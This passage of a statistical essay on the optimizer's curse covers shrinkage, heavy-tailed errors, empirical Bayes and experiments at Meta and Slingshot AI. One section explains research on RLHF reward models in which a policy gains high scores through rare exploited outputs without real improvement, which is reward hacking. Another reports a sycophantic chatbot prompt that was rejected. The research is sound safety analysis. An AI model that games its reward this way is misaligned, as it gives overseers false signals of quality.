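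A mistake that differs between options also changes their order. On titotal's mixed list of well-studied and speculative programmes, an evaluator who assumes σ = 50 for all of them gets the same ranking as without any correction, and so saves 89 lives per million dollars instead of 157.

Knowing which options are noisier isn't always enough either. In the earlier example, the well-studied programme has an estimate of 250 and a correct forecast of 200, while the speculative one has an estimate of 600 and a correct forecast of 120. An evaluator who realises that the speculative estimate is less reliable, but puts its σ at 100, will forecast 300 for that programme and still choose it. They will choose correctly only if they put σ above about 141. If they overstate σ, they will pass over speculative programmes whose estimates are high enough to justify choosing them.

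To be right, σ has to cover every source of error. titotal stresses that faulty assumptions, bad guesses and arithmetic mistakes cause the optimizer's curse just as well as random variation in a trial does. The standard error reported with a trial covers only the random variation. If that standard error is 50 and doubtful assumptions add an independent error with a standard deviation of 194, then σ is √(50² + 194²), or about 200. Someone who used the trial's standard error as σ would treat a speculative programme as a well-studied one.

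The evaluator also has to know how earlier analysts have already adjusted the estimates. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, largely because the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. With a prior mean of zero, that factor is correct if the standard deviation of the errors is about 2.6 times that of the true effects. titotal argues against a further correction for the optimizer's curse because it would discount the same lucky trial result twice. Applying titotal's factor of 0.2 as well would leave less than 3% of the original estimate. titotal is less convinced by GiveWell's view that its close scrutiny of programmes already reduces the curse. Programmes that get equal scrutiny may still have very unequal errors, and ranking them as if their estimates were equally reliable will still favour the noisier ones.

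### Bias

So far we have assumed that the errors average zero. If every estimate is too high by a known amount b, subtracting b before shrinking corrects the bias. If nobody knows about the bias, it raises each forecast by αb. A bias of 100 lives adds 80 to the forecast for a well-studied programme but only 20 to that for a speculative one. So even the same bias in every estimate can change which programme ranks first after shrinking.

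Deliberately pessimistic estimates can also cancel the curse, but subtracting the same amount from every estimate doesn't improve the choice, because the ranking stays the same. In simulations of thirty programmes of titotal's speculative kind, cancelling the curse takes a constant bias of about −350 lives. (The formula gives an average of −365.) The best of the thirty truly saves only about 200 lives, so the evaluator would have to lower every estimate by more than the best programme is worth. About 95% of the estimates would then be too low. The winner's forecast would be right on average, but the forecasts for the other programmes would be far off.

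The necessary pessimism also depends on the number of options. It is about 275 lives for ten speculative programmes and 870 for a million, so the right amount for one list would be too small for a longer one. A shrinkage factor of 0.2 is right for all of these lists.

Biases often differ between estimates, for example when some programmes' sponsors are more optimistic than others. If the evaluator knows which sponsors exaggerate, they can correct each estimate separately. Otherwise, σ should include these differences as another source of error, and repeating the same analysis with more data won't reduce them.

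### Shared errors

Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two options, which is also the fraction of the error variance that all the options share. Only the unshared part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ², can affect the ranking. The table below again uses thirty speculative programmes with σ = 200, and shows the results for an evaluator who wrongly treats their errors as independent and uses a factor of 0.2.

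| Correlation between errors | Average highest estimate | Forecast with α = 0.2 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 457 | 91 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 354 | 71 | 118 |
| 0.9 | 242 | 48 | 173 |
| 1 | 204 | 41 | 204 |

As more of the error is shared, fewer programmes win by luck, so the highest estimate falls and the chosen programme gets better. The evaluator's forecast falls too, when it should rise. titotal warns that people who ignore correlation will overcorrect, as the evaluator does in the last row. Uncorrected estimates would be right on average there, but the evaluator expects the chosen programme to save 41 lives when it saves 204.

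An evaluator who knew about the shared error could do better by estimating it. If the prior mean is zero lives saved but thirty estimates average 150, most of that 150 is probably shared error. The evaluator could subtract the shared part from each estimate and shrink what remains by a factor based on the unshared errors alone. When ρ is 0.5, that factor is one third.

However, a high average also fits Senn's story about families, in which the options are better than usual. Among his hundred compounds, the top estimate is 3 and the others average 1. If the compounds share one true value and have separate errors, the forecast for a compound with an estimate of 1 is 1.01. If their true values are unrelated and they all share a single error, with the same variances as before, the shared error is probably about 1, and the forecast for the same compound is 0.

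A shared error is harmless only when comparing options that share it. Suppose the estimates for ten malaria programmes on a list all depend on one guess about how many people the disease kills. If that guess is too high, all ten will look too good relative to the other programmes, and adding more malaria programmes won't reveal the mistake.

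## When a very high estimate is evidence of a mistake

If true values and errors are both normal, one shrinkage factor is right for every estimate. With a prior mean of 0, an option with an estimate of 8 is worth twice as much, on average, as one with an estimate of 4. Real errors are often less regular. For example, an analyst may usually be off by a little but occasionally enter a cost in thousands instead of millions. Such slips are too rare to matter much for a typical option, but they matter a great deal for the option at the top of a long list, because a slip that inflates an option's estimate is one of the easiest ways for it to rank first.

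### Three combinations of tails

Suppose that true values and errors both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that one option has an estimate of 8. The option could be worth 8 with no error, worth 0 with an error of 8, or anything in between. If both distributions are normal, the most likely explanation is an even split. The density of a value of 4 with an error of 4 is proportional to exp(−16), while the density of a value of 8 with no error is proportional to exp(−32), about nine million times smaller. The posterior mean is therefore 4.

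A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Formally, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one is extreme and the other is ordinary, so an even split is no longer the best explanation.

If only the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high estimate probably contains a very large error and is weak evidence of the option's value. As the estimate increases, the posterior mean rises at first, then falls back toward the prior mean. If only the true values are heavy-tailed, an option with a very high estimate probably is exceptional, and the highest estimates need very little shrinkage.

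For example, suppose the true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors also have a standard deviation of 1, except in the 1% of estimates that are failures, where it is 100. An estimate's size is the only clue to whether it is a failure. In the last column of the table, 1% of the true values come from the distribution with a standard deviation of 100 instead, and all the errors have a standard deviation of 1.

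| Estimate | Forecast, all normal | Forecast, 1% failures | Chance that the estimate is a failure | Forecast, 1% exceptional values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.8% | 2.02 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.33 | 7% | 2.67 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.39 | 54% | 4.61 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 99.9% | 8.00 |

To get the forecasts with 1% failures, we first need the chance that a given estimate is a failure. Ordinary estimates have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and failures have a variance of 1 + 10,000 = 10,001. If f(V; s) is the density at V of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s, Bayes' rule gives

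P(failure | V) / P(no failure | V) = (0.01/0.99) × f(V; 10,001)/f(V; 2).

The forecast should be V/2 if the estimate V is ordinary and V/10,001, which is practically zero, if it is a failure. The posterior mean is the average of these two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each case given V. Failures are rare and spread thinly over hundreds of units, so they account for almost none of the estimates near 2. But ordinary estimates become so scarce above 5 that failures outnumber them above about 6.

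The forecast peaks at 2.33, for an estimate of about 5. An option with an estimate of 8 has a lower expected value than one with an estimate of 2. (A mixture of two normal distributions isn't strictly heavy-tailed, so the forecast does eventually rise again, but it only gets back to 1 when the estimate reaches 10,000.)

Each forecast in the last column is the estimate minus the forecast with 1% failures, because the value and the error add up to the estimate and so their posterior means do too. If both values and errors had the 1% of extreme cases, the forecast for an estimate of 8 would be 4, as in the all-normal case. But almost none of the options with that estimate would be worth 4. About half would be worth roughly 8 and the other half roughly 0.

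Knowing the standard deviation of the errors doesn't help much here. Across ordinary estimates and failures together, it is about 10. Even if this figure is known exactly, putting it into the normal formula gives a shrinkage factor of about 0.01. An option with an estimate of 4 then gets a forecast of 0.04, although such options are worth 1.98 on average. An option with an estimate of 200 gets a forecast of 1.96, although it is worth almost nothing on average.

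Shrinking every estimate by a single factor also leaves the ranking unchanged. Among a thousand options there are about ten failures, and the highest estimate is almost certain to be one of them. That estimate averages about 150, but the option is worth close to zero. Choosing the option with the highest correct posterior mean usually selects one with an estimate between 4 and 5.5, worth about 2.2. So when errors are heavy-tailed, the option with the highest estimate may be a bad choice even if all the options have the same prior and the same error distribution.

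### How rare the failures have to be

Suppose someone must choose between an option with an estimate of 4 and one with an estimate of 8. The first has a forecast of about 2 at any failure rate of 1% or less. The forecast for the second depends almost entirely on the failure rate:

| Failure rate | Forecast for an estimate of 6 | Forecast for an estimate of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.39 | 0.00 |
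| 1 in 10,000 | 2.97 | 0.30 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.00 | 3.55 |
| none | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The two options are equally good when about one estimate in 125,000 is a failure. If failures are more common, the option with the lower estimate is better.

Measuring such a low rate would require checking very many estimates against true values. If an analyst initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then checks n estimates and finds no failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next estimate is a failure. After 98 checks without a failure, that chance is still 1%, so the analyst should forecast a value near zero for the option with an estimate of 8. It would take about 125,000 checks without a failure to justify choosing that option.

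Few organisations learn the true values of that many options. An analyst who understands how failures arise may have good reason to assume a lower rate, such as a program that checks the units of every figure, but the forecast then depends more on that argument than on the track record. Two analysts who agree about every error they have seen can therefore reasonably disagree about whether an estimate of 8 marks the best option on the list or is worthless.

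### When top performers are less able

Even without a separate category of failures, some options may have larger errors than others. If nobody knows which, the errors taken together have heavier tails than a normal distribution, and a very high estimate is a sign that the option's errors are large. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) applies this to judging people and firms, with ability as the true value and performance as the estimate.

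According to a summary on the website The Doctor Will See You Now, five million simulated players each played 50 rounds that ended in success or failure. Each player had a level of skill and a level of dependence, which determined how much one round affected the next. With strong dependence, early success or failure tended to lead to more of the same. The players with the most successes were less skilled on average than players with somewhat fewer.

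A comparison of two players over 50 rounds shows why. The skilled player has a 90% chance of success in every round, regardless of earlier results. The streaky player has a 50% chance in the first round and then repeats the previous result 99% of the time. The skilled player has an 18% chance of exactly 45 successes, against 0.8% for the streaky player. But the skilled player has only a 0.5% chance of 50 successes, against 31% for the streaky player. A score of 45 is therefore strong evidence of skill, while a perfect score is strong evidence of streakiness.

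The effect occurs only when reliability varies a good deal. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) explains that the model assumes players differ less in merit than in how strongly early luck builds on itself. Evaluators must also be unable to see how strong that process is in a given case. Denrell and Liu's later paper, *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, points out that the argument fails in an industry where everyone knows that success leads to more success, because an extreme result then gives no new information about reliability. The paper reports a different pattern for action and adventure films, one such case. Their average ratings rose with ticket sales, then fell, then rose again for the biggest sellers. Films with middling sales had often sold no more than that despite opening in many cinemas.

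Denrell and Liu's 2012 paper also has a model in which performance is skill plus noise. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains that when the noise is large, lucky people of moderate skill outnumber the few extremely skilled people among top performers. But large noise alone can't make top performers less skilled on average than those just below them, since with normal noise expected skill always rises with performance. For expected skill to rise with performance under any prior, the noise must satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio condition, which means that as performance rises, the higher of any two skill levels becomes more likely relative to the lower. Heavy-tailed noise breaks this condition.

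Suppose that half of all firms have a skill of 1, the other half have a skill of 0, and luck follows a Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails. The likelihood ratio for a performance of p is then

(1 + p²)/(1 + (p − 1)²).

The odds that a firm is highly skilled peak at 2.6 to 1, a 72% chance, when its performance p is about 1.6. The chance falls to 55% at a performance of 10 and to 50.5% at 100.

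Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, used the same distributions to simulate an industry of 50 firms. In each period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. When luck was normal and each firm kept the same luck for life, the proportion of highly skilled firms rose over time. With Cauchy luck, it rose at first but then fell back toward 50%, because only firms with extreme luck lasted that long. When every firm got new luck in each period, the proportion kept rising even with Cauchy luck. So when errors are heavy-tailed, screening can still find good options if each round uses a new estimate with independent errors, but not if each round only raises the bar for the same estimate.

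Data on real careers are harder to interpret. Liu and Tsay report an analysis of 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 charts from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 averaged no better than 40th to 45th place with their next single, and acts that had reached places 22 to 30 had the best predicted results next time. Ordinary regression to the mean would bring the top acts closer to the rest but not put them behind. However, the next single's position depends on promotion and fashion as well as talent.

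Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol compared the scores of 59,000 Swedish men on a cognitive test taken for military service with their later earnings. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023), ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. The data are good evidence that ability levels off, but weaker evidence that it falls. Family background could also explain some of the pattern, and a cognitive test leaves out much of what makes someone good at a job.

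Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, had found a similar effect among forecasters. Someone who correctly predicts a huge hit may be a poor forecaster overall, because people who often make extreme predictions are the most likely to get one right.

### When the best options really are exceptional

All these models limit how much ability can vary. If true values have heavy tails and the errors do not, it is a mistake to distrust the top of the list. titotal tested this with the speculative charity programmes, whose errors have a standard deviation of 200 lives saved per million dollars, by replacing the normal distribution of true effects with Student t-distributions. These resemble a normal distribution in the middle but have heavier tails, which grow heavier as a setting called the degrees of freedom falls. At one degree of freedom, the t-distribution is the Cauchy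 distribution.

As the tails got heavier, the top programme's estimate came closer to its true effect, until the two matched fairly well. titotal also tried skewed distributions, in which few programmes do harm, and found little change in the optimizer's curse. The skewed curves differed mainly at the low end, and only the high end affects which programme ranks first.

If the true effects follow a Cauchy distribution and half of them lie within 100 lives of zero, the best of thirty programmes typically saves about 1,400 lives per million dollars, compared with only about 200 if the effects are normally distributed. The second best in the Cauchy case typically saves fewer than 600, so an error of 200 seldom changes which programme comes first. The error in the winning estimate is then close to a random draw, which averages zero. titotal notes that simply giving the true effects a larger standard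 deviation has a similar result, and heavier tails also increase the overall spread.

An evaluator who kept using the factor of 0.2 would forecast 280 lives saved for a programme with an estimate of 1,400, and would instead choose a programme known to save 300. That choice would be right if heavy-tailed errors had produced the estimate, but a very serious mistake if heavy-tailed effects had. Most of the data does little to distinguish these two cases, because they differ mainly in what produced the few highest estimates.

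### Heavy-tailed errors in reward models

AI developers face the same problem when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model, a network trained on human judgements, scores the language model's outputs, and training changes the language model so that its outputs score higher. The score is a value estimate V, equal to the output's true value μ plus an error X.

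*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when this optimisation becomes extreme. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Kwa et al. call a Goodhart effect catastrophic when the score becomes arbitrarily high but the outputs are worth no more than before training.

One of their theorems is about accepting only outputs that score at least t. It assumes that

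- μ and X are independent, and μ has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, which requires that for high thresholds the sum of two independent errors is twice as likely to exceed the threshold as a single error;
- the tail of μ is lighter than that of X, so that for some p greater than 1, t^p × P(μ > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Then E[μ | V ≥ t] approaches E[μ] as t grows, so outputs that pass an extremely high bar are, on average, about as good as unscreened outputs.

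The proof works because, when errors are heavy-tailed, an output's true value barely affects its chance of clearing a high bar. An output worth v clears a bar of t if its error is at least t − v. If the probability of an error above x is 1/x², an output worth 2 is 1.56 times as likely to clear a bar of 10 as one worth 0, but only 1.004 times as likely to clear a bar of 1,000. If the errors are instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, the output worth 2 is about 80 million times as likely to clear a bar of 10, and its advantage grows as the bar rises. A companion theorem covers errors with such light tails. If they are independent of μ, and μ has a finite mean but no upper limit, the expected true value of the accepted outputs grows without limit as the bar rises.

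Developers usually train language models with a penalty rather than a threshold. The penalty keeps the new model close to the base model it started from. It is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over the new model's outputs x, where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the new and base models give to x. Developers hope that if the new model's outputs stay close to familiar ones, the reward model will score them accurately.

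Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed. For any target score and any limit on the divergence, however small, some model has an average score above the target and a divergence below the limit. The theorem doesn't require independent errors, and it applies to language models because each step just adds a token to the text and the score depends only on the finished text.

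A model can raise its average score while staying close to the base model by producing extremely high-scoring outputs extremely rarely. Suppose the base model's chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for large x. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. Raising their frequency to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average score and produces a divergence of about 0.15. If instead one output in 100,000 scores above a million, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003. If scores were normal, a divergence that small could raise the average by at most 0.024 standard deviations. If true values are light-tailed, as the argument assumes, a model this close to the base model can't be much more useful than it, so almost all of the added score is error.

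With light tails and independent errors, the penalty works well. The best model under a penalty with weight β multiplies the base model's probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(V/β). When μ and X are normal with standard deviations τ and σ, this raises the average true value by τ²/β and the average error by σ²/β. The real share of the improvement is therefore τ²/(τ² + σ²), which is the shrinkage factor α again. Kwa and colleagues show more generally that, with light tails and independence, weakening the penalty can make the true value as high as one likes, unless something else bounds it.

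Their result for heavy tails proves that bad models with high scores exist, but not that training will find one. They think an ordinary penalty would more likely let both the score and the divergence grow, which might also improve the true value. They consider catastrophe more likely when developers cap the divergence, because once the score is high, making a model's rare exploits more extreme raises the score more than improving its other outputs does.

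To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 random token strings, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal for Pythia on random strings and for Starling on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

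Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for strings that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, and Llama was astronomically unlikely to write it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, and its divergence from Llama would be 13.35. With the same divergence, a model could restrict itself to roughly the best one in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs.

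These results are reassuring, but the tests measured the distribution of scores, not errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, because otherwise two heavy tails would have to cancel out. The sample size is a more serious limitation. A failure that affects one text in a million has a 98% chance of not appearing among 16,000 texts, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings.

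Light tails also don't guarantee a good outcome if the errors depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which μ is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, while all other options have no error. Every estimate is unbiased and no tail is heavy, yet nearly all the very high estimates belong to mediocre options, because only those have errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected true value goes to 0 as the bar rises. It actually approaches 1, because the better mediocre options need slightly smaller errors to clear the bar, but it never exceeds 1, however high the bar is.

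They suspect that this kind of dependence explains an earlier experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which training too hard against a reward model made outputs worse. Outputs that score highly because of a reward model's errors may also have features that people dislike. Light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't make outputs worse, but the reward models in that experiment may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

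One way to rule out heavy-tailed errors is to cap the reward at a fixed limit. This works if the true values also have a natural limit. But in Kwa and colleagues' example of an AI system that trades stocks, a few huge gains and losses may account for much of the total profit. With a capped reward, the system would have no incentive to choose a trade that earns a hundred times the cap over one that just reaches it.

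## Learning the size of the errors from data

In the charity simulation, titotal chose τ and σ, but someone with a real list of options has to learn both. If the list has many similar options, they can learn a lot about the prior from the estimates, but only if they already know how large the errors are.

### What one estimate per option can reveal

Suppose an evaluator has one estimate for each of a million charity programmes, and the estimates follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 224 lives saved per million dollars. Speculative programmes like titotal's, with τ = 100 and σ = 200, would produce this distribution, but so would programmes with τ = 200 and σ = 100. A programme with an estimate of 600 should get a forecast of 120 in the first case and 480 in the second. The evaluator can calculate the total variance τ² + σ², which is 50,000 here, but every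 way of dividing it between true effects and errors fits the estimates equally well. Another million estimates would make the total more precise but would not help the evaluator divide it.

The shape of the distribution of estimates isn't enough to determine the size of the errors either. An estimate is a true value plus an error, and the sum has the same distribution if the two are swapped. In the earlier example with 1% of extreme cases, the estimates have the same distribution whether the extremes come from failed estimates or from exceptional options. But an option with an estimate of 8 is worth about 0 in the first case and about 8 in the second.

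So the evaluator has to learn about the errors from something other than the list of estimates. In a randomized experiment, the evaluator can use the variation among participants. If a company shows a new design to 10,000 users, it can divide the standard deviation of their outcomes by the square root of 10,000 to get the standard error of their average, which serves as σ. The company can calculate this without knowing the design's true effect.

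### Estimating the prior when σ is known

Empirical Bayes methods use the estimates for many similar options to work out the prior, then shrink each estimate toward it. The classic example is the James–Stein estimator of 1961. Suppose n options have independent normal errors with the same known σ. The analyst picks any number m to shrink toward, adds up the squared distances S = Σ(V(i) − m)², and forecasts

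V(i) − [(n − 2)σ²/S] × (V(i) − m).

The fraction in square brackets estimates 1 − α. If the true values come from a normal prior with mean m, S averages n(τ² + σ²), and the n − 2 makes the fraction equal 1 − α on average.

James and Stein proved that with three or more options, these forecasts have a lower expected total squared error than the original estimates. This holds for any fixed set of true values and any choice of m, so the prior doesn't have to be right, or even exist. Many statisticians resisted the result at first (Walters 2024, *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*). For thirty programmes like titotal's speculative ones, using these forecasts reduces the typical error from 200 lives to about 100. An analyst who knew the prior exactly could reduce it to 89.

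The guarantee covers only the total over all the options, so shrinking may worsen the forecast for a programme that is truly far better than the others. The improvement is smaller if m is far from most of the true values, because S is then large and the formula barely shrinks the estimates.

In practice σ usually differs between options, and analysts estimate m as well. Walters describes how to do this when measuring, for example, how much schools improve their pupils' test scores. The analyst estimates each school's effect and its standard error, then takes the average effect as m. Next, the analyst subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimated effects to get τ², and calculates a separate shrinkage factor for each school. For titotal's speculative programmes, the subtraction would be 50,000 − 40,000 = 10,000, which gives the correct τ of 100.

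With only thirty programmes, though, the evaluator would be unlikely to get that answer. By a formula that Walters gives, the estimate of τ² would have a standard error of about 13,000, which is more than τ² itself. Nearly a quarter of the time, the subtraction would give a negative number. Evaluators usually then set τ to zero, so every programme gets the same forecast. To bring the standard error down to a quarter of τ², the evaluator would need about 800 programmes. If the programmes were well studied, about 50 would be enough, because most of the variance in their estimates would come from real differences between them.

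A mistake about σ distorts the shrinkage factor more here than it does with a fixed prior. An evaluator who thinks σ is 50 when it is 200 will subtract only 2,500 from 50,000 and conclude that τ is about 218. The shrinkage factor then comes out at 0.95, when it should be 0.2. With titotal's prior, the same mistake gave 0.8. The evaluator has counted the error variance they overlooked as real variation between programmes, so they take the data as evidence that the estimates need almost no correction.

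### Tweedie's formula

The methods above summarise the prior by its mean and standard deviation. Tweedie's formula gives the posterior mean for a prior of any shape, without the analyst having to work out that shape. According to Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), Robbins first reported the formula in 1956.

Let g(μ) be the density of the true values, and let the errors be normal with standard deviation σ. The density of the estimates at v is then

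f(v) = ∫ g(μ) φ(v − μ) dμ,

where φ is the density of the errors. Increasing v slightly changes φ(v − μ) at a rate of φ(v − μ) × (μ − v)/σ², so

f′(v) = ∫ g(μ) φ(v − μ) (μ − v)/σ² dμ.

By Bayes' rule, g(μ)φ(v − μ)/f(v) is the posterior density of μ given an estimate of v. Dividing both sides by f(v) therefore turns the integral into a posterior average:

f′(v)/f(v) = (E[μ | v] − v)/σ².

The left-hand side is the slope of log f at v. Rearranging gives

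E[μ | v] = v + σ² × (slope of log f at v).

The formula uses the density of the estimates, which the analyst can observe, instead of the prior. Above the bulk of the estimates, higher ones are usually rarer, so the slope of the log density is negative and the formula lowers the forecast. If the estimates are normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, the slope at 4 is −2. With σ² = 1, the forecast for an estimate of 4 is 4 − 2 = 2, as in the usual shrinkage formula.

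But the formula still multiplies the slope by σ². If σ² were 0.5, the same estimates would give a forecast of 3. Geneticists use the formula to correct the apparent effects of genetic variants that stand out in large studies. To handle σ², they divide each estimated effect by its standard error, so that σ is 1 for every variant, as *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* explains. They then estimate f by counting how many results fall in each of a series of equal intervals.

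This works best where there are many results. The highest estimates matter most to someone choosing the best option, but they are few and far apart, so the slope there depends largely on how the analyst smooths the counts.

The assumption of normal errors also matters most for the highest estimates. In the example with 1% of extreme cases, f is almost flat around 8, so the formula gives a forecast of about 8. This forecast is right if the extreme cases are exceptional options, but far too high if they are failed estimates.

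### A second estimate of every option

A second estimate of every option may reveal σ when nobody can calculate it. Suppose two analysts evaluate each programme independently, with errors of the same size. Their estimates differ only because of their errors, so the variance of the difference is 2σ². The covariance between their estimates is τ², because the true value is all the estimates have in common. Dividing the covariance by the variance of a single estimate gives α, which is also the correlation between the two analysts' estimates.

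The method fails if both analysts make the same mistake about a programme, perhaps because they rely on the same trial. Suppose the true values and the shared mistakes each have a standard deviation of 1, and each analyst's private errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. A single estimate then has a variance of 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25. The covariance between the two analysts' estimates is 2, because it includes the shared mistakes as well as the true values. Calculating α from this covariance gives 2/2.25 = 0.89, but the correct value is 1/2.25 = 0.44.

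Adding more analysts makes the agreement look better without solving the problem:

| Number of estimates averaged | α suggested by their agreement | Right α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A hundred analysts would agree almost perfectly about each programme, and half of the variation in their average would still be error. Every estimate of a programme repeats a mistake specific to that programme, so a programme can still win because of its mistake. The shared errors discussed earlier affected all the options equally, so they didn't help one beat another. An ensemble of reward models trained on the same human judgements can also agree because the models repeat the same mistakes.

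Finding the mistakes requires comparing the estimates with true outcomes. The slope of a line that predicts true values from estimates is α, whatever the errors consist of. In this example, twenty options with known outcomes would give the slope a standard error of about 0.11, small enough to distinguish 0.44 from 0.89. The outcomes can be noisy, as long as their noise is unrelated to the errors in the estimates. They also don't have to come from a random sample of options, since Senn's line had practically the same slope for winning compounds as for random ones.

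Twenty outcomes are enough only because everything in the example is normally distributed, so the same slope is right for every estimate. We could learn almost nothing from them about a failure that affects one estimate in ten thousand.

### Product experiments at Meta

To shrink the results of Meta's product experiments toward zero, Mudd and colleagues need a value for τ. They estimate it from a collection of past experiments, again treating the noise as known. Their "hybrid" method then adds a second adjustment, which gives each experiment its own prior variance:

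(V² + τ²)/4.

So a result far from zero gets a wider prior and less shrinkage. The table compares the forecasts when τ and σ are both 1.

| Measured effect | Forecast, ordinary shrinkage | Forecast, hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.24 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 7.54 |

Mudd and colleagues prove that the hybrid correction approaches zero as the measured effect grows. The method in effect assumes that extreme results come from exceptional product changes, not from failed measurements. In their simulations, ordinary shrinkage is best when the normal prior is correct, but it does worse than no correction when true effects have very heavy tails. The hybrid method improves on the uncorrected results at every tail weight they tried.

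The methods could be checked against 167 experiments in which Meta had later tested the same change again on different users or advertisers. The uncorrected results missed the second result by 0.00128 on average, measured as a relative change in the outcome. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average miss by 12%, and hybrid shrinkage by 21%. The second results also contain noise that no forecast could predict, so the methods' improvement against the true effects was probably larger. Ordinary shrinkage did worse than the hybrid method because it pulled the winners down too far, which suggests that some changes really were exceptional.

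In a shorter 2025 version of the paper, Mudd and colleagues also report that the 90% intervals were right 92% of the time for the uncorrected results and 91% of the time for both kinds of shrinkage. So the standard errors were already about the right size, and the correction mainly improved the forecasts.

Repeating an experiment shows which results were due to luck, but the repeat can also contain the same mistake as the original. If a logging fault records false clicks for a new design, it may do so in both tests. A change that raises clicks but slowly drives users away could also look good both times. The 167 repeats are therefore strong evidence of how well Meta can predict its own measurements, but weaker evidence of what the changes are worth to the company.

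### Prompt changes for a chatbot

*SAGE*, the earlier example of heavy shrinkage, had much less data. Slingshot AI used a team of AI agents to improve the instructions for Ash, its mental-health chatbot. In each of eight cycles, the agents studied recent conversations and proposed new instructions. The company tested one to three candidates on real users for about 48 hours, then adopted the one that most increased the share of users who returned the next day. In one cycle no candidate beat the existing instructions, so the company kept them.

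*SAGE* estimates the prior from all 19 candidates, including the losers. The first winner's measured gain of 5.91%, with a standard error of 5.00%, shrinks to 1.63%. The fifth cycle's winner had a smaller measured gain, 5.12%, but a standard error of only 2.43%, so its corrected gain is higher, at 2.56%. Compounding the seven corrected gains gives 13.2%, compared with 29.4% before the correction. The paper's 95% interval runs from 4.4% to 22.7%.

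That interval treats the estimated prior as exact, although 19 candidates are very few for estimating τ. A rough calculation with Walters's formula gives τ² a standard error about as large as the estimate itself. If τ were zero, the corrected gain would be about 7%, and if τ² were twice the estimate, it would be about 16%. *SAGE* also simulates the selection of winners and subtracts the average overestimate, which gives 11.1%. But the simulation uses the same estimated prior and standard errors, so it can't show whether those are wrong. Retention across the whole app rose by 13.7% over the same period, but without a control group, we can't tell how much of that came from the new instructions.

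The standard errors also cover only the measurement of retention. The company ultimately wants to improve users' mental health, and the paper acknowledges that retention is a convenient stand-in for that. In the fourth cycle, a candidate that made the chatbot briefer had an acceptable effect on retention, but 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% under the existing instructions. The company rejected it after a separate check for sycophancy. Testing that candidate on a million more users would have reduced its standard error almost to nothing without revealing the problem, because every retention test repeats the error that comes from using retention to estimate what the instructions do for users.

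### Using fresh data instead of a prior

A company that tests two designs once has nothing from which to learn a prior. Berman and colleagues compared ways to correct the winner's estimate in experiments of this kind, and they begin by separating two meanings of "winner's curse". The "selective" curse is the disappointment of someone who takes the winning estimate at face value. The "global" curse is the winning estimate minus the true value of the best option. Subtracting one from the other cancels the winning estimate and leaves

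selective curse − global curse = regret.

In Smith and Winkler's example with options one unit apart, the winning estimate exceeds the chosen option's true value by 0.54 on average (the selective curse) and the best option's true value by 0.22 (the global curse). The difference, 0.32, is the regret, which is the average value lost by not choosing the best option. A firm setting a budget for the design it is about to launch needs a fair forecast for that design, so it should lower the estimate by 0.54. Lowering it by 0.22 suits a firm that wants to know how good its best idea is, perhaps because it plans to keep testing.

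Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two treatments and between 20 and 100 participants, running each version 20,000 times. They varied the gap between the treatments from zero to one standard deviation of individual outcomes. To forecast the chosen treatment without bias, they recommend a method called cross-fitting when the gap is half a standard deviation or less, and no correction when it is 0.8 or more.

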